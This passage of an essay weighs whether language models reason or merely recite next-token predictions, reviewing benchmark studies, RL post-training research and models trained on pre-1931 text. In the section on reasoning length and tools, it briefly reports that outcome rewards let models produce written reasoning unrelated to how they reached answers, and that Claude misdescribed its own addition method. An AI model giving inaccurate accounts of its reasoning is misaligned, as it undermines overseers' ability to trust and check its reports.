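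This is direct evidence against the claim that models only look up what somebody wrote. But the five million passages were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the passages they found were so relevant, and partly because it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication. They also left out the influence of post-training, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve memorized solutions.

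A model that learns a method from documents doesn't just look up stored answers, as Block's machine does. But slopes and two-step sums are standard exercises, and a pupil who has learned the steps by rote may get stuck when a teacher changes the exercise slightly.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the usual assumptions behind 11 tasks. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where the number after 8 is written 10. This works like ordinary addition, except that we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. For 27 + 45, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 73, whereas in base ten it would be 72.

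GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2 per cent of sums right in base ten but only 38.6 per cent in base nine. Misunderstanding the instructions might have caused part of the gap, so the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one in base nine, and it was right 90 per cent of the time. They then tried showing it worked examples first.

| Base | Correct with no examples | Correct after 16 worked examples |
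|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. This gap is easier to explain if GPT-4 relied on something like the addition table that Lindsey and colleagues later found in Claude than if it applied a general method that works in any base. Such a table would give 4 as the last digit of 6 + 8, which is right in base ten, but in base nine the last digit is 5.

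The other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8 per cent of the time, but only 53.6 per cent when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50 per cent. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when the researchers changed the language to number lists from one instead of zero. Accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent, when the premises contradicted common sense.

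Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together in different proportions, and the results with worked examples support this. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand base-nine sums, yet they more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 must therefore have already had much of the method but been bad at applying it without examples. People would also be slower in base nine and might make more mistakes under time pressure, but someone who understood why we carry at ten would be unlikely to get three sums in five wrong, as GPT-4 did.

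### Right answers that are unlikely sentences

A critic who thinks a model is fundamentally a text predictor should be able to predict where it will fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained to produce likely text would do worse when the correct answer was unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

When GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, it succeeded with 51 per cent of those that encoded ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of those that encoded improbable strings of words. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't. It also mattered how common the task was. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the web than a shift of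 12, and with a shift of 12 GPT-4 wrongly decoded a remark about planning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model decodes letters unreliably, so that a coded word fits the right answer 20 times better than it fits some wrong answer. Bayes' rule multiplies this by how common the two answers are:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{code})} = 20 \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

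If both answers are equally common, the model favors the right one by 20 to 1. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common in that position, the model favors the wrong one by 5 to 1. A model that decoded perfectly would not have this bias, because no wrong answer would fit the code. The bias therefore appears where a model's method is unreliable, and it should shrink as the method improves.

McCoy and colleagues' follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. It did substantially better on many of the tasks but showed the same kinds of bias. People also fall back on likely sentences, for instance when they overlook a misprint. But the group predicted the models' failures from the training objective alone, and the prediction largely came true. This is some of the best evidence that next-token prediction affects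 everything a model does.

### Old sums with new numbers

Altered rules may be too harsh a test, since they demand something unusual. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes. They varied the names and numbers in 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, to produce 50 versions of each. A pupil who can solve the original should be able to solve every version, but the 25 models tested generally did worse on the new ones. In a separate test, adding a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that the models don't really reason.

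*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the first test on 20 of the models, all openly available. Only eight models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. With just 100 original problems, a model that solves 85 could easily have scored several points above or below its true ability by luck, so a small drop on the new versions may be due to chance. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and the harder arithmetic accounted for half of the eight significant changes. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats the researchers tried.

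So the evidence from changed names and numbers was weaker than it first looked. Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat the test with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops and whose results are harder to dismiss. Newer models seem to have mostly overcome that problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 problems with seven kinds of change, each applied at increasing strength. Performance collapsed under distracting material only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also performed well under most changes of wording and format.

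A test designed to rule out memorization can't do so if the model has trained on it. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the altered problems and notes that they were public before the model's training cutoff. A good score could therefore come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the altered versions.

Current models show a similar pattern on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on AIME problems disguised in 13 ways, including distorted syntax and text laid out as a visual pattern. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Openly available models lost far more, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped to zero on some of the disguises.

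The small losses show that the best models no longer depend on a problem's usual appearance, but they don't rule out memorization. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and disguising them leaves the answers unchanged, so a model that recognized the original problem could reproduce a memorized solution. Changing the numbers is a better test for memorization because it changes the answer.

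### Towers and river crossings

Apple's researchers tried to avoid the web altogether by using puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles to test models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at around eight. As the puzzles got harder, every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on all four. Close to that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the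 correct procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same level of difficulty.

Critics soon found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In it, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat without leaving anyone unprotected with someone else's partner. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, points out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The models had therefore lost marks for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

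Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results measured how long a model can write without making an error. If a model writes each token correctly with probability *p*, it completes a list of *T* tokens without an error with probability *p*<sup>*T*</sup>. At ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes 2,550 tokens. A model that gets 999 tokens in 1,000 right would complete it correctly only about 8 per cent of the time, even if it understood the puzzle perfectly. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

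Neither objection fully refutes the findings. Impossible puzzles don't explain why Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, usually going wrong after about four. Length limits don't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, because a 2,550-token solution would use only a small part of the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. The program he asked for is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can write it from memory.

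Shojaee and colleagues suspected that Claude did better at the Tower of Hanoi because the web has more examples of it than of large River Crossing puzzles. If so, the contrast between 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and four in River Crossing is better evidence that next-token prediction is a trick than the paper's more famous finding, that accuracy collapses on larger puzzles. People also make mistakes when listing the 255 moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution, but they don't usually find an 11-move River Crossing puzzle harder.

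These were models of early 2025, and the results tell us little about where today's models would fail.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designs tests that people find easy and that stored knowledge shouldn't help with much. In its latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system plays unfamiliar computer games without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

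On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. The scores differed because the foundation used two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model what is on the screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so it gives the fairest comparison between them. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing long records.

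A person playing a new game remembers what the red button did ten minutes ago, but a model that loses track of this may fail even after working out the rule correctly. Judging by the two scores, Astra seems to have lost many of its points on the Standard harness this way. But good record-keeping is also part of solving an unfamiliar problem, and OpenAI's engineers supplied some of it. So 99.9 per cent is a fair score for the whole system, while 62.7 per cent is a better guide to how the model compares with its rivals.

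The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so models are unlikely to have memorized the solutions. However, developers have known since March what kind of game to expect, and could have trained their models on many similar ones. Chollet himself saw this weakness in benchmarks. The rise of more than 60 points in six months could mean that models became much better at exploring the unknown, or that they became much better at this type of game. Either way, critics can no longer cite the test as something these systems can't do.

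### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the best available test of whether models can go beyond their training text. If nobody has solved a problem, no web page contains the answer, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it.

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. The research organization Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra, with a fixed budget, on 68 that professional mathematicians still hadn't solved, and reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it solved two. Because Epoch chose the problems beforehand, the result gives a success rate, about 3 per cent, which can't be calculated from a collection of successes alone.

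A problem listed as open may already have been solved, however. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe using Google's Gemini to work through about 700 problems that Bloom's list gave as open. They settled 13, but eight of these already had published solutions that the list had missed. Only the other five solutions seemed to be new, and the researchers concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without anyone recognizing the source.

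Even here, showing that an answer is new takes a careful search by experts, who can miss earlier work. Showing that the method is new is harder still. A model might prove a new theorem by applying a known technique to a problem where nobody had bothered to try it. Even if this is only the recombination that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, the model has to identify a technique that applies and make the details fit, which a student who had only memorized the textbook couldn't do. The five solutions are good evidence that models can do this, but they aren't evidence that models invent new kinds of mathematics.

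OpenAI has made much larger claims. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for a special class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. People still need to check whether the formal statements in those proofs match the manuscripts' claims and whether the results are new, because Lean can't. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts. If even a modest share are correct and new, it will be very hard to argue that models can only return what people have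 written.

### What follows for "indefinitely many other" actions

The best evidence that next-token prediction is a cheap trick came from models of 2023 and 2024. Later models have passed most of the tests that those models did badly on, or close versions of them, and have proved things that apparently nobody had proved before. Part of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning rather than next-token prediction. But a critic who says that a conversing machine can do nothing beyond what it was prepared for now has to explain the proofs.

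Dennett obviously meant a wide variety of actions, since even a pocket calculator can do indefinitely many things if each addition counts as one. Language models meet that standard too. They can write programs, analyse contracts and occasionally settle an Erdős problem, so his claim about breadth has held up so far.

The failures also count against another of Dennett's assumptions, that abilities come in the same combinations as they do in people. GPT-4 could count in base nine and add in base ten but was bad at adding in base nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make a hundred correct moves in one puzzle but only four in an easier one. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but on the Standard harness it fell well short of a full score in games that people can finish without instructions. In Dennett's test for great cities, a visitor who hears a symphony orchestra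 can safely assume that the city also has plumbers. A language model is more like a city with a superb orchestra but no running water in some districts. A conversation with it is good evidence that it can do many other intelligent things, but weak evidence that it can do any particular one, even one that would be easy for a person who talked as well.

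## How much of present ability comes from next-token prediction?

GPT-4.5 in the imitation game, Claude in the river-crossing puzzles and the Gemini system that settled Erdős problems had all been through post-training. But the argument that these systems rely on a trick is about next-token prediction on human text. If post-training supplied their abilities, we can't use their successes or failures to judge whether prediction requires a model of the world or is a trick.

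In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues against dismissing language models as mimics. His claims are strongest for models with tools and memory and weaker for plain chatbots, and he makes very few about base models.

### What developers add

Post-training uses examples of good replies, people's preferences and answers that a computer can check. Training on the example replies is still next-token prediction, but on selected text. Developers also train models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, as Keller and Eisenmann describe.

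Training on preferences or checkable answers usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. For preferences, the score normally comes from a second network that has learned to imitate human raters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a simple check can replace that network in mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code on test cases. This method needs correct answers, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that these are often hard to obtain.

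### One sum, scored in two ways

Suppose nine out of ten web pages that work out 27 × 14 give the correct answer, 378, and the tenth gives 368 because the writer made a mistake. The table compares a model that gives each answer as often as it appears on the web with one that is nearly always right, treating each answer as one token.

| Model | Probability of 378 | Probability of 368 | Average prediction loss | Average reward |
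|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the web | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.90 |
| Nearly always right | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 bits | 0.999 |

Pre-training favours the model that matches the web, because that model has lower loss. A reward of 1 for answering 378 and 0 for any other answer favours the accurate model.

Intermediate steps also affect the two scores differently. If a web page gives only the answer to 27 × 14, a model has a higher loss if it predicts "27 × 10 is 270" next. Training on the reward makes any steps that tend to end in 378 more likely, even if no person would have written them.

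In a common version of this training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score depends on how the others did:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of eight attempts reach 378, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A<sub>i</sub>* is about +1.73 for the two right attempts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

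The model has to produce a solution at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can reinforce it, and at first it can produce only solutions that pre-training has made likely enough to occur. Reinforcement learning might still take the model further. Programs that learn Go this way start from random moves and end up beating the best human players.

### What a base model can do with 256 tries

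Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes better use of old ones. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If it has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of doing so at least once is

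$$1-(1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one 10 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 90 per cent of the time and the harder one never.

| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better than the base model when each gets one try at a problem, but the base model solves almost every problem when given 256 tries. Training has therefore made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

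Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. A trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the American school contest. Its base model solved the same 19 and four others. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 120 AIME problems.

| Base model and test | Source | 1 try, before and after | 256 tries, before and after |
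|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, new contest problems | Yue and colleagues | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Yue and colleagues | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Zhang and colleagues | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | Zhang and colleagues | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |

Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores on the hardest mathematics problems, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. Among the six AIME problems they could judge clearly, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to five. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results,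 because a program has to pass every test case. However, the starting models in the programming tests had already had some post-training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 primary-school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But the study also found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

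Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base model however many tries they were given, so distillation extended the range of problems it could solve. Distillation is itself next-token prediction, though on better text than the web usually offers, so prediction can do more than copy. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that supervised examples can create abilities, while reinforcement learning may only amplify existing ones.

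### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where reinforcement learning had changed Qwen3-4B's solutions. They had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement in single-try performance.

Some of the effective changes were trivial. The trained model often started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its score from 10 to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, whether or not there was something to check, lowered the base model's score to 4.5 per cent.

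The base model chose 96 per cent of the tokens, but that doesn't measure its share of the reasoning. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each. A chess master who overruled a beginner on one move in 25 could likewise decide many games, even though the beginner chose most of the moves. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out good decisions when it is given them, but not how much those decisions came from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues say that it also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

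### Building new steps from old ones

When a model trained on the web shows an apparently new ability, nobody can be sure that the ability was absent from the training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pre-training a small transformer on an artificial language with known rules. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another might allow "bc" to become "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

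The harder strings needed more single-rule steps than the model had room to write. On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules into single steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Its pre-training text contained no such steps, and the researchers could check that most of the new ones were valid rather than lucky errors.

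This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a procedure. The procedure was a fairly small invention, though, since the pre-trained model had already learned every rule and failed partly because it ran out of room. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits that also worked with new variables.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the two sides disagree because they start from models with different abilities. If a base model sometimes finds complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If the model has mastered the separate skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it the combination. If it lacks the skills themselves, it probably needs more examples first. To support the second case, Qu cites an experiment in which models that had learned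 two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other.

In Qu's tests on three small models, some models could perform every separate skill reliably but still didn't improve, because they never happened to produce a complete solution during training. This follows from the scoring formula, under which a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for these models to start improving.

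### Room to write, and tools

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. To give the product of 27 and 14 immediately, it has to do all the work within that amount. If it first writes down 270 (27 × 10) and 108 (27 × 4), it only has to add them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes computing at answer time as a separate way to improve a model, roughly interchangeable with more training on hard reasoning problems.

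Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from making better use of the length allowed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-4B's solutions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, at several length limits. At the tightest limits, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models did better at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, where they scored 68 per cent and the starting models scored 44 per cent. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80 per cent on the same problems.

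When the starting models already had enough room, training mostly made them more accurate. Problems that only the trained model could solve in eight tries never added more than 2.1 percentage points to the score. But all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, so Yang's results apply to a late stage of post-training and can't show what a pure base model lacks.

A model doesn't always reach its answer by the reasoning it writes down. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) stresses that the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A model can therefore earn the reward even if its written reasoning had little to do with the result. Similarly, Claude said it did an addition by carrying the 1, but its internal activity showed that it had used another method.

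Some of a system's present ability also comes from its tools. A model with a calculator only has to identify when to multiply, enter the right numbers and use the result. The calculator does the multiplication, so it would be odd to attribute either the product or a calculator error to next-token prediction.

Long tasks with tools are also where reinforcement learning seems to add most. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that act, see what happens and act again, as in writing code or querying a database. On these tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of the versions from before this training, however many tries both had. Yet when both versions faced the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step less than half the time, in both a coding task and a game about crossing a frozen lake. Its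 advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers planted an error, it chose the better step about two thirds of the time. In the game, it went on to succeed from such positions in 51 per cent of cases, against 39 per cent for the earlier version.

One possible reason is that people mostly publish finished work, so web text contains relatively few records of someone making a mistake, noticing it and recovering. A model's training also includes none of the consequences of its own mistakes until it starts to act.

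### Credit and blame

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among solutions the base model can already produce, then most of what current models can do comes from next-token prediction. A sound solution to a contest problem rarely arises by chance, so a base model that finds one in 200 tries must have learned a good deal from predicting text. Most of the models' remaining limits would also come from prediction. Critics could object that pass@k is a generous measure. We wouldn't say that a student could solve a problem if she got it right once in 200 attempts and couldn't tell which attempt was right. Reliability and judgement about when to check are part of being able to do mathematics, and reinforcement learning improves at least the reliability.

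If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the charge that prediction is a trick could be true of base models but not of the systems people use, which would have learned from the consequences of their answers as well as from human text. Defenders of prediction would also have less evidence for their view. Sutskever argued that predicting text well requires understanding, and a proof written by a model that learned to prove things through rewards would be poor evidence for that.

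Dennett's breadth claim doesn't depend on how much of present ability comes from next-token prediction, because it is about whatever holds the conversation, however it was made. The trick argument is more vulnerable on this point because it starts with a claim about how the machine learned.

For mathematics problems with a single answer, the evidence favours selection. For combining known skills and recovering from errors, it favours some creation, though this builds on skills from earlier training. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a basic skill it lacked altogether. But they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably give their leading models far more reinforcement learning, and they don't release the base versions, so outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the systems that prove new theorems.

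## What evidence could settle which description fits?

"Trick" and "intelligence" make poor hypotheses because neither predicts much. When a model solves a new puzzle, a critic can call it a better trick, and when it fails an easy one, a defender can call it a lapse. Four more specific hypotheses about how a model produces its answers are easier to test:

- **Retrieval:** the model finds stored text that resembles the question and adapts the wording.
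- **Patchwork:** the model combines many heuristics, each of which works for a limited class of inputs.
- **Partial world models:** the model tracks the states and rules of some subjects but not others, and these pieces are poorly connected.
- **Integrated world model:** the model uses one connected structure for everything it knows, so a change to one fact affects every answer that depends on it.

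| Test | Retrieval | Patchwork | Partial world models | Integrated world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rules | Answers by the old rules | Right only where an old heuristic still works | Adapts in some subjects | Adapts in every subject it knows |
| Rare topics | Right if someone wrote the answer | Right if the question resembles a common type | Right if the topic follows rules the model tracks | Right if the answer follows from anything it knows |
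| Longer problems | Fails beyond the stored lengths | Fails where the heuristics run out | Lasts longer, then loses track | Makes occasional slips at a steady rate |
| Causal interventions | One stored answer replaces another | Some answers change, but related ones don't | Related answers change within a subject | Every answer that depends on the change follows it |
| Transfer to new tasks | Needs examples of the new task | Needs examples unless old heuristics apply | Quick within a subject | Quick across subjects |

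Most critics think models rely on something like retrieval or patchwork, and most defenders think they have some kind of world model. But as Beckmann and Queloz emphasize, one model can use several methods, so the right hypothesis may differ from task to task. For example, a model might recite song lyrics by retrieval but use a partial world model to follow a chess game.

A patchwork of heuristics and a partial world model are the hardest descriptions to tell apart, because enough heuristics can cover a subject almost completely. The clearest difference is whether related answers change together. If someone tells a language model that a character has moved from Paris to Lima, and it has a partial world model, its answers about the character's time zone, currency and weather should all change.

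### How much should a result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule says how far a result should shift our confidence in a hypothesis *H*:

$$P(H \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{result})}$$

Suppose researchers give a model two tests. In the first, it explains the rules of chess. In the second, it reads a page of rules for a board game the researchers have just invented, then has to play legally and spot other players' illegal moves. The "after" columns in the table show what a critic and a defender should believe if the model passes the second test. All the numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

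| Hypothesis | Chance of explaining chess | Chance of passing with the new game | Critic, before → after | Defender, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 99% | 2% | 40% → 5% | 5% → 0.2% |
| Patchwork | 99% | 10% | 40% → 24% | 15% → 3% |
| Partial world models | 99% | 50% | 15% → 45% | 40% → 35% |
| Integrated world model | 99% | 90% | 5% → 27% | 40% → 63% |

The chess explanation doesn't change either person's probabilities, because all four hypotheses predict it equally well. If the model succeeds at the new game, the critic's combined probability for the two world-model hypotheses rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and the defender's rises from 80 to 97 per cent. If the model fails, the critic's combined probability falls to 10 per cent, and the defender's probability for an integrated world model falls from 40 to 9 per cent.

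Possible contamination makes a pass much less informative. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the game was in the training text, in which case any model would pass. The chance of a pass under retrieval then rises from 2 per cent to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31 per cent. After the same adjustment to the other rows, a pass raises the critic's probability for a world model of either kind to only 34 per cent.

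### Models trained on old text

One way to limit contamination is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. It also describes a modern twin with the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computation.

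Python did not exist in 1930, so the researchers gave both kinds of model example functions followed by programming exercises, with 100 attempts at each exercise. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with size. Their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one exercise, the models were given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward, and they had to write the decoder. An old-text model solved it by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

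Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the function has only three plus or minus signs, so a program that copied it and flipped one at random would be right a third of the time. The success is evidence against pure retrieval, because the training text contained no Python, but it is very weak evidence against patchwork. A longer program that combined several ideas from the examples would be much better evidence for a world model.

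The twin models also did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, so those abilities don't seem to depend on anything specific to web text. The model trained on old text did worse on knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap between the two.

Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. The model contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which both came after its cutoff. Such leaks can come from modern documents with wrong dates or from old books with new introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

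Researchers also measure a model's prediction loss on descriptions of events from different years. The loss is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict. For Levine and colleagues' model, it rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports a rise even for a model whose training text contained one of the histories used in the test, so a rise isn't enough to show that the cutoff worked. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget what happened later doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

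Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious test of this kind, described in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). He suggests giving a system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If no later text leaked into the training data, success would be extremely strong evidence against retrieval. We would learn little from failure, because nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too. Models trained on old text are also held back by poor transcription. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

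People also disagree about what such a discovery requires. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that scientific discovery is a search for the shortest description of the observations. If he is right, a good enough predictor with enough data should eventually make such a discovery. The alternative is that some discoveries require a new kind of explanation, as when Max Planck broke with classical physics in 1900. A model could then summarize the physics of 1899 perfectly without reaching Planck's idea.

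The study of parallel physical worlds takes a more practical approach by testing current models on the physics of invented worlds. It separates four steps: finding a regularity in observations, stating it so that someone else can apply it, predicting new results, and reviewing the theory. Scoring each step separately can show where a model fails, which a single question about general relativity can't.

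### Removing one topic

Researchers can also remove a topic from the training text instead of a time period. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) aims to train models that know as little medicine as possible but keep related knowledge such as biology. It uses medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but the same design could help distinguish the four hypotheses.

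The questions have to separate facts that a model can only learn from facts that it can work out. Nobody can work out a drug's brand name from biology, so every hypothesis predicts that a model trained without medical text will fail to name it. But someone who knows how blood clots can work out that a drug which blocks clotting will make a cut bleed longer. A model that relies on retrieval should fail this question too, while one with an integrated world model should answer it.

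The filtering also has to remove short passages inside documents that are mostly about something else. The researchers filter individual tokens as well as whole documents because they found that models can learn from such passages. Otherwise, a novel with one accurate paragraph about insulin could spoil the experiment.

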